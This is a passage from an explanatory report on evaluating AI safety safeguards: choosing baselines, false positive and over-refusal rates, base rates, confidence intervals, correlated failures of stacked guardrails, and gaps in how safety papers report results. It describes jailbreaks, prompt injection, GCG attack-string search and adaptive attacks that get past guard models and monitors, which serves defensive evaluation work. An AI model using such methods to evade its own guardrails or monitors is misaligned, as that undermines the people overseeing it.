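# Choosing fair baselines and reporting costs when evaluating AI safety interventions

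## Safeguards, baselines and costs

A safety intervention is any change a developer makes to an AI system to reduce harm, such as extra training, a written instruction to the model, or a separate program that screens users' requests. To measure how well an intervention works, researchers send a set of harmful requests through the system, count how many produce a harmful result, and compare that count with the count under another condition, called the baseline. The difference is the reported reduction in harm. It depends on the baseline as much as on the intervention, and it doesn't include any way the intervention made the system worse for people with harmless requests.

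A safeguard's measured benefit can vary widely with the baseline, even when every figure is correct. Suppose a company adds a filter to its chatbot and tries 1,000 harmful requests, of which 60 succeed. The company's previous model, which had no filter, answered 400 of the same requests, so the company can report an 85% drop in harmful answers. But the current model also had better safety training than the old one, and it answers only 100 of the requests with no filter at all. Against that baseline, the drop is 40%. An engineer then replaces the filter with one sentence in the model's standing instructions, telling it to decline requests that could help someone do harm. Again 60 requests succeed, so the filter has no advantage over the added sentence.

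### Where safeguards act and what they do

Some interventions change the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of AI risks and safeguards, describes how developers remove hazardous material from the training data, reward answers that human raters approve of, train the model on examples of attacks, or try to suppress particular knowledge the model has already learned. A safety prompt, like the engineer's sentence above, adds text to the model's input without changing the model.

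Other interventions add components around the model. A guardrail is any component that checks the model's inputs, outputs or actions. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sorts guardrails by when they work: before the model receives a request, during its computation, or after it produces an answer. An AI agent, a system that runs commands and edits files on its own, can also be checked just before an action takes effect. A filter is a guardrail that blocks or reroutes automatically, usually with a classifier, a model trained to sort content into permitted and forbidden. A monitor flags activity for review but may not stop it.

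Tests of these components often use jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. A prompt injection hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads, to make the agent act against its user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent with two guardrails. One component scans incoming material for injections, and a classifier judges the agent's riskier actions before they run.

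The most obvious result of a guardrail firing is a refusal, where a stock apology replaces the answer. The model may also refuse on its own, and the two kinds of refusal can look alike to the user. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle several media, counts them separately as system-level and model-level refusals. A fallback is milder because the user still gets an answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the company re-runs certain flagged requests on a less capable model and labels the reply with that model's name, but it blocks outright any attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning. An evaluator who counts only refusals will miss the drop in answer quality caused by a fallback.

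In Claude Code's auto mode, a blocked agent receives the reason and may look for a safer route. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and hands the decision to a person. A monitor that only logs has no immediate effect, so its benefit depends on whether somebody reads the log and acts on it. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, ranks the possible actions on a request as allow, warn, redact and refuse, but cautions that the label "redact" does not show what information remains in the delivered text.

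Restrictions on who may use a system also belong here. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* lists these "access safeguards" alongside safeguards inside the system and "maintenance safeguards", which keep the others effective as new jailbreaks appear.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

A benign request is one that the policy in force is meant to allow. Suppose the invented company tests its filter on 1,000 benign requests as well as the 1,000 harmful ones. The filter flags 750 of the harmful requests (true positives) and passes the other 250 (false negatives, or misses). It flags 50 benign requests (false positives) and passes 950 (true negatives). The false positive rate is the share of benign requests or actions that a guardrail flags or blocks, here 5%. The miss rate is 25%.

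That miss rate is much higher than the 6% of harmful requests that succeed, because the model refuses 190 of the 250 that the filter missed. The attack success rate, which is the share of harmful attempts that obtain a harmful result, describes the whole system. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if it gets past both the guardrail and the model's own training, so they separately measure how many attacks the guardrail alone lets through.

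The measured success rate of an attack also depends on the number of attempts allowed. In one chart of prompt-injection results, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts success within ten attempts. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance, at least one of ten would succeed with probability 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. Real attempts are not independent. Some requests fail every time, which lowers the figure, but an attacker who learns from each failure raises it. Adaptive tests account for this learning by letting the attacker know the defence and adjust to it, which makes them harder to pass than a fixed list of old jailbreaks.

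Over-refusal is the refusal of benign requests, whether by the model or by a guardrail. Test sets for it use harmless questions that contain alarming words. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of automated safety tests, gives the example "how to kill a Python process", a question about stopping a program. Suppose the invented model refuses 20 benign requests on its own, and 10 of those are among the 50 that the filter flags. The complete system then refuses 60, an over-refusal rate of 6%, and the filter accounts for four percentage points of that rate beyond the model's own refusals.

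An error rate means little without the policy that separates benign requests from harmful ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though they are very likely harmless. Anthropic counts those blocks as false positives. A company that defined the same requests as forbidden could report a lower false positive rate for an identical filter.

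Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the filter flags a request. This choice, called the operating point, determines both the misses and the false positives. With a lower threshold, the hypothetical filter might flag 900 harmful and 250 benign requests; with a higher one, 500 and 10. Reporting the misses from the first setting with the false positives from the second would describe a result that the filter cannot achieve at any single threshold. The number of false positives for each harmful request caught also depends on the base rate, the share of real traffic that is harmful, which is normally far below the half used in this test.

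An intervention's utility loss is the amount by which it lowers performance on legitimate tasks. This includes losses that counting refusals would miss. If a model solves 80 of 100 mathematics problems before extra safety training and 77 after it, the utility loss is three percentage points, even if the model attempted every problem both times.

### The possible baselines

Suppose the hypothetical filter has two stages. A fast check flags items, and a slower check reviews the flagged items and releases some of them. The company can then compare the complete filter with five other systems.

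| System tested | Harmful requests that succeed, of 1,000 | Benign requests refused, of 1,000 | Question that comparison with the full filter answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, full filter | 60 | 60 | |
| Current model, no intervention | 100 | 20 | What does the filter add to this model? |
| Previous model, no filter | 400 | 10 | Has the product as a whole become safer? |
| Current model, one-line safety prompt | 60 | 30 | Does the filter beat something almost free? |
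| Current model, 40% of requests blocked at random | 60 | 412 | Can the filter tell harmful from benign? |
| Current model, first stage of the filter only | 50 | 210 | What does the second stage contribute? |

The second row is the undefended baseline, which is the same model tested in the same way without the intervention. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compares rival guardrails similarly, keeping the agent fixed and changing only the guardrail. A comparison with the previous version mixes the filter's effect with the effects of every other change between releases. That comparison is still useful to a customer deciding whether to upgrade, or to a developer who has changed only one component.

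"No intervention" may also differ from what people currently do. For example, Anthropic calls the miss rate of its auto mode a substantial improvement for users who had turned off all permission prompts, but "arguably a regression" for users who had been reading each one carefully.

In the table, random blocking prevents as much harm as the filter. The filter blocks 800 of the 2,000 requests, or 40%. Blocking 40% at random stops 40 of the 100 harmful requests that would have succeeded. The filter also stops 40, because the model would have refused the other 710 harmful requests it flags anyway. The difference is that the filter blocks 5% of benign requests, while random blocking blocks 40%. Mahato measures this difference as selectivity, the share of risky requests on which a system intervenes minus the share of matched benign ones. The hypothetical filter's selectivity is 75 − 5 = 70 points,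 and random blocking's is zero on average. The tie on harm also depends on the mix of requests. In ordinary traffic with few harmful requests, the filter would block about 5% of all requests, and random blocking at that rate would stop only about 5 of the 100 harmful requests that would have succeeded.

Testing a safeguard with and without one of its parts shows what that part is for. Adding the second stage to the hypothetical filter lets ten more harmful requests through but avoids blocking 150 benign ones, so its purpose is to make the filter more useful. Anyone who judged it by attack success alone would remove it. Anthropic publishes auto mode's error rates this way, for the first stage alone and for both stages together.

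Another baseline is what an attacker could do without the model. It does not fit in the table because it removes the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) builds a framework around "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds beyond existing technologies. The UK's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) used existing tools such as internet search as the comparison in its "human uplift" evaluations. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also counts proprietary models among the alternatives an attacker might use. If a filter blocks a question that a web search answers in full, the attack success rate falls, but the attacker is delayed only briefly.

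One weakness of this baseline is that it moves as models spread. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk across successive releases can compound into a large one, even when each looks acceptable. The term "baseline" can also mislead, because *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses "baseline risk" to mean the risk with no significant use of AI, whereas in most tests of filters the baseline is an AI system without the filter.

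### What deployers and users pay

The drawbacks of an intervention affect both users and the deployer, which is whoever runs the system for others. Users are affected first, when the system refuses benign requests, gives weaker answers after a fallback, or gives wrong answers because safety training has made the model less capable. The deployer is affected later, if customers leave.

Average delay is easy to measure, but it doesn't show which users wait. Wang and colleagues calculate it by subtracting the mean response time of the bare model from that of the model with its guardrail. OpenAI says on a help page for its GPT-5.6 models that some cybersecurity and biology requests undergo additional checks, and that after a run of requests its systems classify as risky, the checks may temporarily apply to everything the account sends. A security professional could therefore face a delay on every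 message while the mean for all users barely changed.

Guardrails also use computing resources, which Wang and colleagues measure by the increase in peak GPU memory. The deployer usually pays for these, but users can pay part of the cost. Anthropic charges for requests that its classifiers block before the model produces any output, but only in the categories where it says false positives are rarest.

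Reviewers spend time confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. The quality of their work can fall as the volume rises. Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve many actions in a row stop paying attention. The work can also shift to customers. Under the arrangement in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, automated systems send their flags to the customer's own staff, and a customer who chooses to keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account pays for the storage.

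Keeping that data also has a privacy cost. Some misuse can be seen only across many sessions, so a monitor needs a record of them. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum of 30 days for keeping prompts and outputs from the company's most capable models, with automated review of the stored data and a temporary exemption for some business customers. Every user under the default loses some privacy, including those whose requests no filter flags.

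### Refusing everything, refusing nothing

Readers can't distinguish a good intervention from a useless one if a report gives only the attack success rate or only the over-refusal rate, because a useless intervention can score perfectly on either. A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but an over-refusal rate of 100%, while one that refuses nothing has no over-refusal but answers every harmful request it can.

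Some published measures come close to rewarding a system that refuses everything. The "non-harmful rate" in *UniSAFE* counts a refusal as safe, so such a system would get full marks. To guard against this, the benchmark also reports the share of safe outputs that involved no refusal.

Merging harm and cost into one score does not remove the difficulty, because the score can depend on the mix of harmful and benign requests. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses the F1 score, which counts refusals of harmful requests as hits, refusals of benign ones as false alarms, and failures to refuse harmful ones as misses. F1 is twice the hits divided by the sum of twice the hits, the false alarms and the misses. On 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign requests, refusing everything scores 2,000/3,000, or 0.67, which looks respectable.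 With nine benign requests for each harmful one, the same behaviour scores 0.18.

If every harmful request that fails in the invented test counts as refused, the current model scores 0.94 with or without the filter, even though the filter prevented 40 harmful answers and turned away 40 more benign requests. That tradeoff may be worthwhile if the harmful answers concern biological weapons, but not if they are rude jokes. Readers need both counts to judge it.

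## What error rates mean at realistic volumes

Most test sets contain a far larger share of harmful requests than real traffic does, so a filter's blocks are correct much more often in a test than in deployment. Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones with a false positive rate of 0.5%. Each day, the filter would block 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 of the 999,900 benign ones, so fewer than 2% of its blocks would be correct. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign requests, the same filter would block 950 harmful requests and 5 benign ones, so more than 99% of its blocks would be correct.

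### How many blocks are correct

Statisticians call the share of flags that are correct the precision, or positive predictive value. If π is the base rate, s the share of harmful requests that the filter catches and q its false positive rate, then

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)q).

The same relation is simpler in odds. The odds that a block is correct equal the odds that a random request is harmful, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, s/q. Here the ratio is 0.95/0.005 = 190, which turns odds of 1 to 9,999 into odds of about 1 to 53. For half the blocks to be correct, the ratio would have to be 9,999, so a filter that catches 95% of harmful requests would need a false positive rate below 0.01%.

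The same limit applies in other fields, even at much higher base rates. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns tools for predicting violent re-arrest, calculates that at a base rate of 1% the likelihood ratio must be at least 99 for half the flags to be correct. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests language models as detectors of faulty citations. At a base rate of 2%, only 4% of the flags from GPT-5.1 would be correct. The base rate doesn't affect which detector has the higher likelihood ratio, so a balanced test can still show which of two tools is better, though not whether the better one is good enough to use.

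Low precision matters most where a person has to handle every flag. If each flag takes two minutes to review, the day's 5,095 flags take 170 hours, so about 21 people would have to work full eight-hour shifts to find 95 harmful requests. An automatic filter needs no reviewers, and it still lets 99.5% of benign requests through.

Checking only where harm is more likely can raise precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends limiting some checks to high-value decisions, such as a large money transfer, where the base rate is higher. Suppose 90 of the 100 harmful requests fall among 50,000 requests about computer security, and the company runs its filter only on those. With unchanged error rates, the filter would catch about 86 harmful requests and wrongly block about 250 benign ones, so about a quarter of its blocks would be correct.

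But the error rates would probably change, because benign requests about a dangerous subject look more like harmful ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested classifiers for cyberattack requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14% of benign prompts about security. At 14%, the company's narrower filter would wrongly block about 7,000 of the 50,000 requests, more than the company wrongly blocked when it checked every request.

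A single false positive rate is therefore an average over a particular mix of traffic. If 1% of benign requests concerned security and the rest resembled ordinary coding prompts, those two rates would average 0.44%. The filter would block one in seven requests from security professionals, even though most users would hardly notice it.

### Interruptions per session

A filter that rarely blocks a benign request can still interrupt many sessions, because each session contains many requests. If a benign session contains 20 requests and each has an independent 0.5% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%.

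Independence is a poor assumption here, because someone whose work resembles misuse will keep sending requests that resemble misuse. If all the wrong blocks fall on 2% of users, who each face a 25% false positive rate, the overall rate is still 0.5% and the average session still contains 0.1 wrong blocks. But only about 2% of sessions are interrupted, and users in those sessions lose an average of five requests out of 20.

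When wrong blocks cluster among a few users, the filter interrupts a smaller share of sessions but makes the product close to unusable for those users. Clustering by subject has a similar effect within one person's work. A biologist may have no trouble drafting emails, for example, while the filter blocks half of their questions about one experiment. The error rate per request doesn't show these patterns, but a company can detect them by counting wrong blocks per user and per subject.

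### Relative and absolute reductions

Suppose 4% of harmful requests succeed without the filter and 1% succeed with it. The relative reduction is 75%, and the absolute reduction is three percentage points. If the baseline is instead an older model on which 40% succeeded, the reductions become 97.5% and 39 points. Both measures increase, so neither corrects for a weaker baseline. Readers need both success rates and a description of the system behind each.

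The choice of baseline also changes how many benign requests are wrongly blocked for each harmful answer prevented. On the day's traffic above, going from 4% to 1% prevents three harmful answers, because the other 92 correct blocks fall on requests that would have failed anyway. The ratio is therefore nearly 1,700 to one, compared with 128 to one when measured against the old model.

Medical researchers have worked on part of this problem for longer. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the CONSORT guidelines for publishing trials, recommends giving both relative and absolute effects for any yes-or-no outcome. Relative effects tend to vary less across groups with different starting risks, but on their own they can lead readers to overrate a treatment when the outcome is rare. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites earlier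 reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trials reported both. Relative effects are also less reliably stable for safeguards, since a filter that stops three quarters of crude requests may stop hardly any skilled ones.

### Comparing detectors at the same false positive rate

A detector that catches 90% of harmful requests is not necessarily better than one that catches 80%, because its operator may have set a lower threshold. A fair comparison sets both detectors to the same false positive rate on the same benign requests, then measures the share of harmful requests each one catches.

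Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The ROC curve plots the share of harmful requests caught against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The area is also the average share of harmful requests caught over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, but a company that can't tolerate a false positive rate above 0.5% will only use the first two-hundredth of that range.

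Two detectors with the same average can make very different errors, as a hypothetical pair shows. Detector A identifies 60% of harmful requests with no false positives but can't distinguish the other 40% from benign requests. Detector B gives every harmful request a fairly high score, but it gives equally high scores to 40% of benign requests.

| False positive rate allowed | Harm caught by A | Harm caught by B |
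|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 60% | 1% |
| 20% | 68% | 50% |
| 40% | 76% | 100% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Of the two, only detector A is useful as an automatic filter on a large service. Detector B would be the better choice for a cheap first check before a more careful one, provided the careful check could handle 40% of all traffic.

Real monitors show a milder version of the problem. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tests monitors for AI agents that combine observable signals with the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. On two data sets, the monitors had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.93. At thresholds meant to keep false positives within 5%, they caught 64% and 72% of the targets, both below the 80% the researchers had required in advance.

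Setting two detectors to the same nominal false positive rate doesn't guarantee that their actual rates will match either. In the same work, on requests unlike those used for development, thresholds meant to allow 5% false positives produced 3.3% for a monitor using only observable signals and 2.1% for the combined one. The combined monitor also caught more, 71% against 62%, so it was better on both measures. If it had produced more false positives than the other monitor, those figures wouldn't have shown which was better.

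### Small tests and paired comparisons

If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 3%. A system with a true rate of 3% would withstand 100 independent attacks with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%, close to the conventional 5% threshold. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of a shortcut. After n operations without a given complication, the upper 95% limit on its true rate is about 3/n, if n is above 30. By this rule, a company needs about 3,000 attacks without a success to support a claim that fewer than one in 1,000 succeeds.

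Estimating a false positive rate also requires a large sample. A filter that blocks none of 300 benign requests may still have a false positive rate of 1%, which would mean blocking 10,000 benign requests a day at the volume above.

The usual formula for error bars fails for results like these. It gives a 95% interval of p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the sample size, so the interval has no width when p is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with known true rates. The formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions.

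They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an adjusted formula that gives 0 to 3.7% for no successes in 100 trials. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the observed data, doesn't solve the problem. In simulations from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), bootstrap intervals contained the true rate only 69% of the time with 15 test items, compared with 96% for Wilson intervals.

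All these formulas assume independent attempts, but many attack sets consist of a few templates with different requests pasted in. If 100 attempts come from ten templates, and all attempts from the same template succeed or fail together, the test contains only ten independent results. With no successes in ten, the true rate could be as high as 26%. An interval also applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried.

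Running the same prompts with and without a safeguard gives a more precise comparison than using separate sets, because a difficult prompt is difficult in both conditions. Suppose 10 of 100 attacks succeed without a filter and 4 succeed with it. If the 4 are among the original 10, six outcomes changed, all in the filter's favour. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all six would go the same way only 3% of the time. The totals would be the same if nine attacks succeeded only without the filter, three only with it, and one in both conditions, but a split at least as uneven as nine to three would occur 15% of the time under the same assumption. Some attacks succeed only when the filter is on because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs.

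In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested one safeguard that runs the model on several slightly altered copies of a prompt and uses the majority response. It lowered attack success from 74% to 65% over 300 attempts. The 95% intervals for the two rates overlap slightly, but pairing the attempts by request shows that 43 succeeded only without the safeguard and 15 only with it, a split that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.0003).

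### Stacked safeguards

Developers often stack several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) connects this practice with defence in depth, a principle of nuclear and other safety-critical engineering, and examines whether AI safety techniques fail in the same ways. A second safeguard adds less protection when its failures overlap with those of the first.

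Let X₁ equal 1 when an attack gets past one safeguard and 0 when it doesn't, and let p₁ be the probability that it does. Define X₂ and p₂ in the same way for another safeguard that judges the same request. The attack succeeds only if both variables equal 1. Their covariance is the probability of that event minus p₁p₂, and the standard deviation of X₁ is √(p₁(1 − p₁)). The correlation r is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so rearranging gives

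residual success = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each safeguard misses 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, r is zero and 1% of attacks get past both. If r is 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.09, or 4.5 percentage points, and 5.5% get through. The second safeguard still stops 45% of the attacks that the first misses, but a company that multiplied the two miss rates would underestimate the share of attacks that get through by a factor of 5.5.

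Two safeguards' failures can be correlated even if the safeguards share no components. Suppose each safeguard misses 55% of the hardest tenth of attacks and 5% of the rest, so each misses 10% overall. Even if their failures are independent within each group, 3.25% of all attacks get past both, so r = 0.25.

Correlations are also hard to compare between pairs of safeguards with different miss rates. If one safeguard misses 10% of cases and the other misses 50%, at most 10% of cases can get past both, so r can't exceed 0.33. Although 0.33 looks modest, it would mean that the weaker safeguard catches nothing the stronger one misses.

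In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often two safeguards miss the same action, using 560 agent actions that should be blocked and no adaptive attacker. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. 5.2% got past both judges, compared with the 1.1% expected if their failures were independent, which gives a correlation (r) of about 0.43. Pairing a judge with a set of 174 text-matching rules worked better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than the judge did, but only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent.

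Yang found no clear correlation in the data but doesn't claim to have established independence. The rules also missed 53% of the actions in a separate collection about cloud systems and other infrastructure. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's overall miss rate by a fifth, so an evaluation of the rules alone would have recorded a clear improvement. But the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through.

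False alarms combine differently, because any one layer can block a request. If seven layers each wrongly block 1% of benign requests, together they block 6.8% if their errors are independent and 1% if they all wrongly block the same requests. When layers make more of the same errors, they let more attacks through but block fewer benign requests.

### A seven-layer stack, measured

These formulas assume that the layers don't affect one another when they judge the same request. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested what happens when they do. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023: a separate guard model, two classifiers that read the model's activations, two filters for unusual text, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and the majority vote over altered copies. They then ran an automated search for prompts that would get 100 harmful requests past each safeguard and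 past all seven together. The search used information about the defence it was attacking. They measured false refusals on 100 matched benign requests.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| The other six, assembled | 57% | 82% |
| All seven, assembled | 2% | 83% |

If the full stack refused exactly the benign requests that at least one safeguard refused on its own, its false refusal rate would be 60%. The measured rate was 83%, and the stack refused 23 requests that no safeguard had refused alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between safeguards, since the system prompt and the majority vote both change the responses that other safeguards then judge.

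The calculation for independent errors counts the bare model's own eight refusals once for every layer. It gives 81%, which looks close to the measured rate. If those refusals are counted only once and no safeguard reverses them, the predicted rate under independence is about 68%, well below the measured rate.

Predictions for attacks were also too optimistic. When the six safeguards other than the guard model were tested separately, all six failed on 47% of attacks, so the predicted success rate against the six combined was 47%. The actual rate was 57%. With the guard model included, the difference was too small to measure because the guard model stopped almost every attack by itself. Adding the other six safeguards to it lowered attack success by about one percentage point, which was within the noise, and raised false refusals by 57 points.

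The other layers might have been more worthwhile against a different attack. When a language model rewrote the requests, with about a thirtieth as many attempts, 19% of attacks got past the guard model instead of 3%.

The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to current commercial systems. Five of the seven safeguards barely reduced attack success from the main search, and few companies would deploy such a stack. Llama-2-7b-chat refused half the matched benign requests before any safeguard was added and all of them with the full stack, so comparing predicted and measured refusals was uninformative for that model. The experiment still shows clearly that adding up separately measured error rates can give the wrong total, even when the rates come from the same model and the same requests.

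### The base rate and the cost of a mistake

Test results can't be used to calculate the base rate, and a filter's flags on live traffic are a poor guide to it. The standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, subtracts the false positive rate, q, from the share of traffic flagged and divides the result by s − q. With the 5,095 daily flags in the earlier example, a false positive rate of 0.50% gives an estimate of 100 harmful requests. A rate of 0.49% gives about 206, and a rate of 0.51% gives a negative number. Live traffic is much better for estimating the false positive rate, since nearly every flag is a false positive. Anthropic has published live rates for Claude Fable 5.

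*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that reported no failures in one set of conversations, and argues that without independent human labels such a result puts no upper limit on the true failure rate. The same is true of a filter that flags nothing. Human labeling is expensive when harm is rare, because a reviewer who read 30,000 random requests from the company's traffic would expect to find only three harmful ones. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* therefore recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates. For the filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, precision is 16% if one request in 1,000 is harmful and 0.2% if one in 100,000 is.

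Even when the base rate is known, somebody has to decide how many wrong blocks to accept to avoid one miss. Kramár and colleagues report that they set thresholds and ranked classifiers by combining error rates, with a weight of 5 on misses, 50 on false positives in ordinary traffic and 2 on false positives among benign security prompts. Because the weights apply to rates and benign requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, a single miss counts far more than a single wrong block of an ordinary request, even though the weights of 50 and 5 seem to favor users' convenience over safety. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, one miss counts as much as about 1,000 wrong blocks of ordinary requests.

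An earlier version of the work gave misses a weight of 1. For the classifier chosen for further experiments, that setting lowered false positives on ordinary prompts from 0.7% to 0.2% but raised misses on disguised attacks from 42% to 70%. The combined error score still fell from 2.64% to 0.88%, because misses counted for less. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from first place to eighth, although its own error rates were the same under both weightings.

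## What safety papers report and leave out

Readers can repeat the calculations above only if a paper gives its baseline, both error rates and the number of prompts. Nobody appears to have counted how many papers in a representative sample of AI safety research report an undefended baseline, a false positive rate or a running cost. The available evidence consists of counts on related questions and close studies of a few evaluations.

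### Partial counts

In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) cite a review by Röttger and colleagues that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. Only 12 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Kaiyom and colleagues add that developers who publish safety results generally choose a narrow and idiosyncratic set of tests, which makes companies' results hard to compare.

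*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) audits reporting practice in papers that use language models to score benchmarks of any kind, not specifically in safety papers. An automated coder recorded whether each paper's evaluation had been repeated, and a person then coded 30 of the papers without seeing the automated answers. They disagreed about one paper, with the person finding repeated evaluations in 5 of the 30 and the automated coder in 6.

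Agreement on 29 papers out of 30 is less impressive than it looks, because two coders who usually answer "no" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Coders with these totals would agree on 70% of papers by chance, so κ is (0.967 − 0.70)/0.30, or 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. The coding was therefore reliable, but the sample was small. If the 30 papers were a random sample, the true share of papers with repeated evaluations could be from 7% to 34%.

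Other researchers describe gaps in earlier evaluations. Xin, Chen and colleagues, in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write that previous jailbreak evaluations tested models without the content filters normally deployed with them. *From Defender to Devil?* (2025) criticises testing a defence against one risk at a time, because a change that reduces one risk can alter others. These descriptions are weaker evidence than a count of papers with such gaps, since anyone introducing a new test has a reason to stress the flaws in older ones.

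In a 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues found guardrail research fragmented, with no comprehensive way to evaluate guardrails, and proposed measuring security, efficiency and utility together. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* takes a similar approach to agents that act in a real or simulated physical environment. It also distinguishes the share of unsafe instructions that get past the guardrail from the share that end in harm. The second figure is typically lower because the agent sometimes fails to carry out an instruction. A paper that reported only that figure could credit the guardrail with preventing harm that the agent's own failure prevented.

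### Small data sets and inconsistent set-ups

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, examine how researchers choose prompts, run attacks and score the responses. It is a position paper, so its examples support an argument and don't estimate how common each problem is. They report that widely used jailbreak data sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, that researchers often test on a subset, and that many papers explain the selection poorly or not at all. Their examples include evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts.

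Beyer and colleagues say that papers rarely report confidence intervals for attack success rates. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Beyer and colleagues also calculate that key results in a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues would have been inconclusive if the paper had used only public data sets and not large internal ones as well.

Some safety evaluations still use small tests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a critique of attack success rates, uses 50 prompts and three small models. If 25 of 50 attempts succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 37% to 63%. The paper acknowledges that the full experiment was not repeated and does not claim statistical significance.

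Papers often leave out details of their set-up, and a larger sample would not correct for differences in those details. Beyer and colleagues varied such details while running the same attack, GCG, on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GCG automatically searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request.

| Change to the set-up | Attack success rate |
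|---|---|
| None (Meta's prompt template, strict filtering of the attack string, 16-bit weights) | 77% |
| Hugging Face's prompt template | 85% |
| Filtering from a popular GCG implementation | 78% |
| Attack string may contain non-ASCII characters | 73% |
| 8-bit weights | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

These differences matter mainly when researchers copy the undefended rate from another paper instead of running both conditions themselves with identical settings. A defence with no effect, tested on the 8-bit model and compared with a published rate of 85%, would seem to lower the attack success rate by 14 percentage points.

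The last row is a particular problem for safety prompts, which usually go in the system message, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. "No intervention" could mean either the default system message or no system message. A safety prompt that left attack success at 60% would look 17 points better than the first baseline and 13 points worse than the second.

Beyer and colleagues also acknowledge practical reasons for these limitations, including limited computing power. With its default settings, GCG runs the model 256,000 times for each prompt, and few university groups have the computing power to do this for a full data set. They accept that a small, noisy test can still show that an idea is worth pursuing. But they argue that small tests don't save computation for the field as a whole, because each later group has to rerun every rival method on its own subset of prompts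 to make a fair comparison.

Cost is a much weaker excuse for leaving out over-refusal. Beyer and colleagues point out that a test of benign prompts needs only one response per prompt, with no search for an attack. The difficulty is finding good prompts. The clearest sets are small, and some larger ones include requests that a model could correctly refuse under some developers' policies, such as help writing an imitation phishing email to learn the warning signs.

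### A defence that changed its own score

In *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026) re-examined their own earlier tests of three defences on eight open models that accept images and text. The problem was the scoring, which counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any entry from a keyword list. The list included the single words "harmful", "unsafe" and "unethical".

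One of the defences was a prompt telling the model to reason about safety before responding, starting with whether the text asked for "harmful, illegal, or unethical content". If the model answered a harmless question normally but first wrote that the request was not harmful, illegal or unethical, the keyword rule counted the answer as a refusal.

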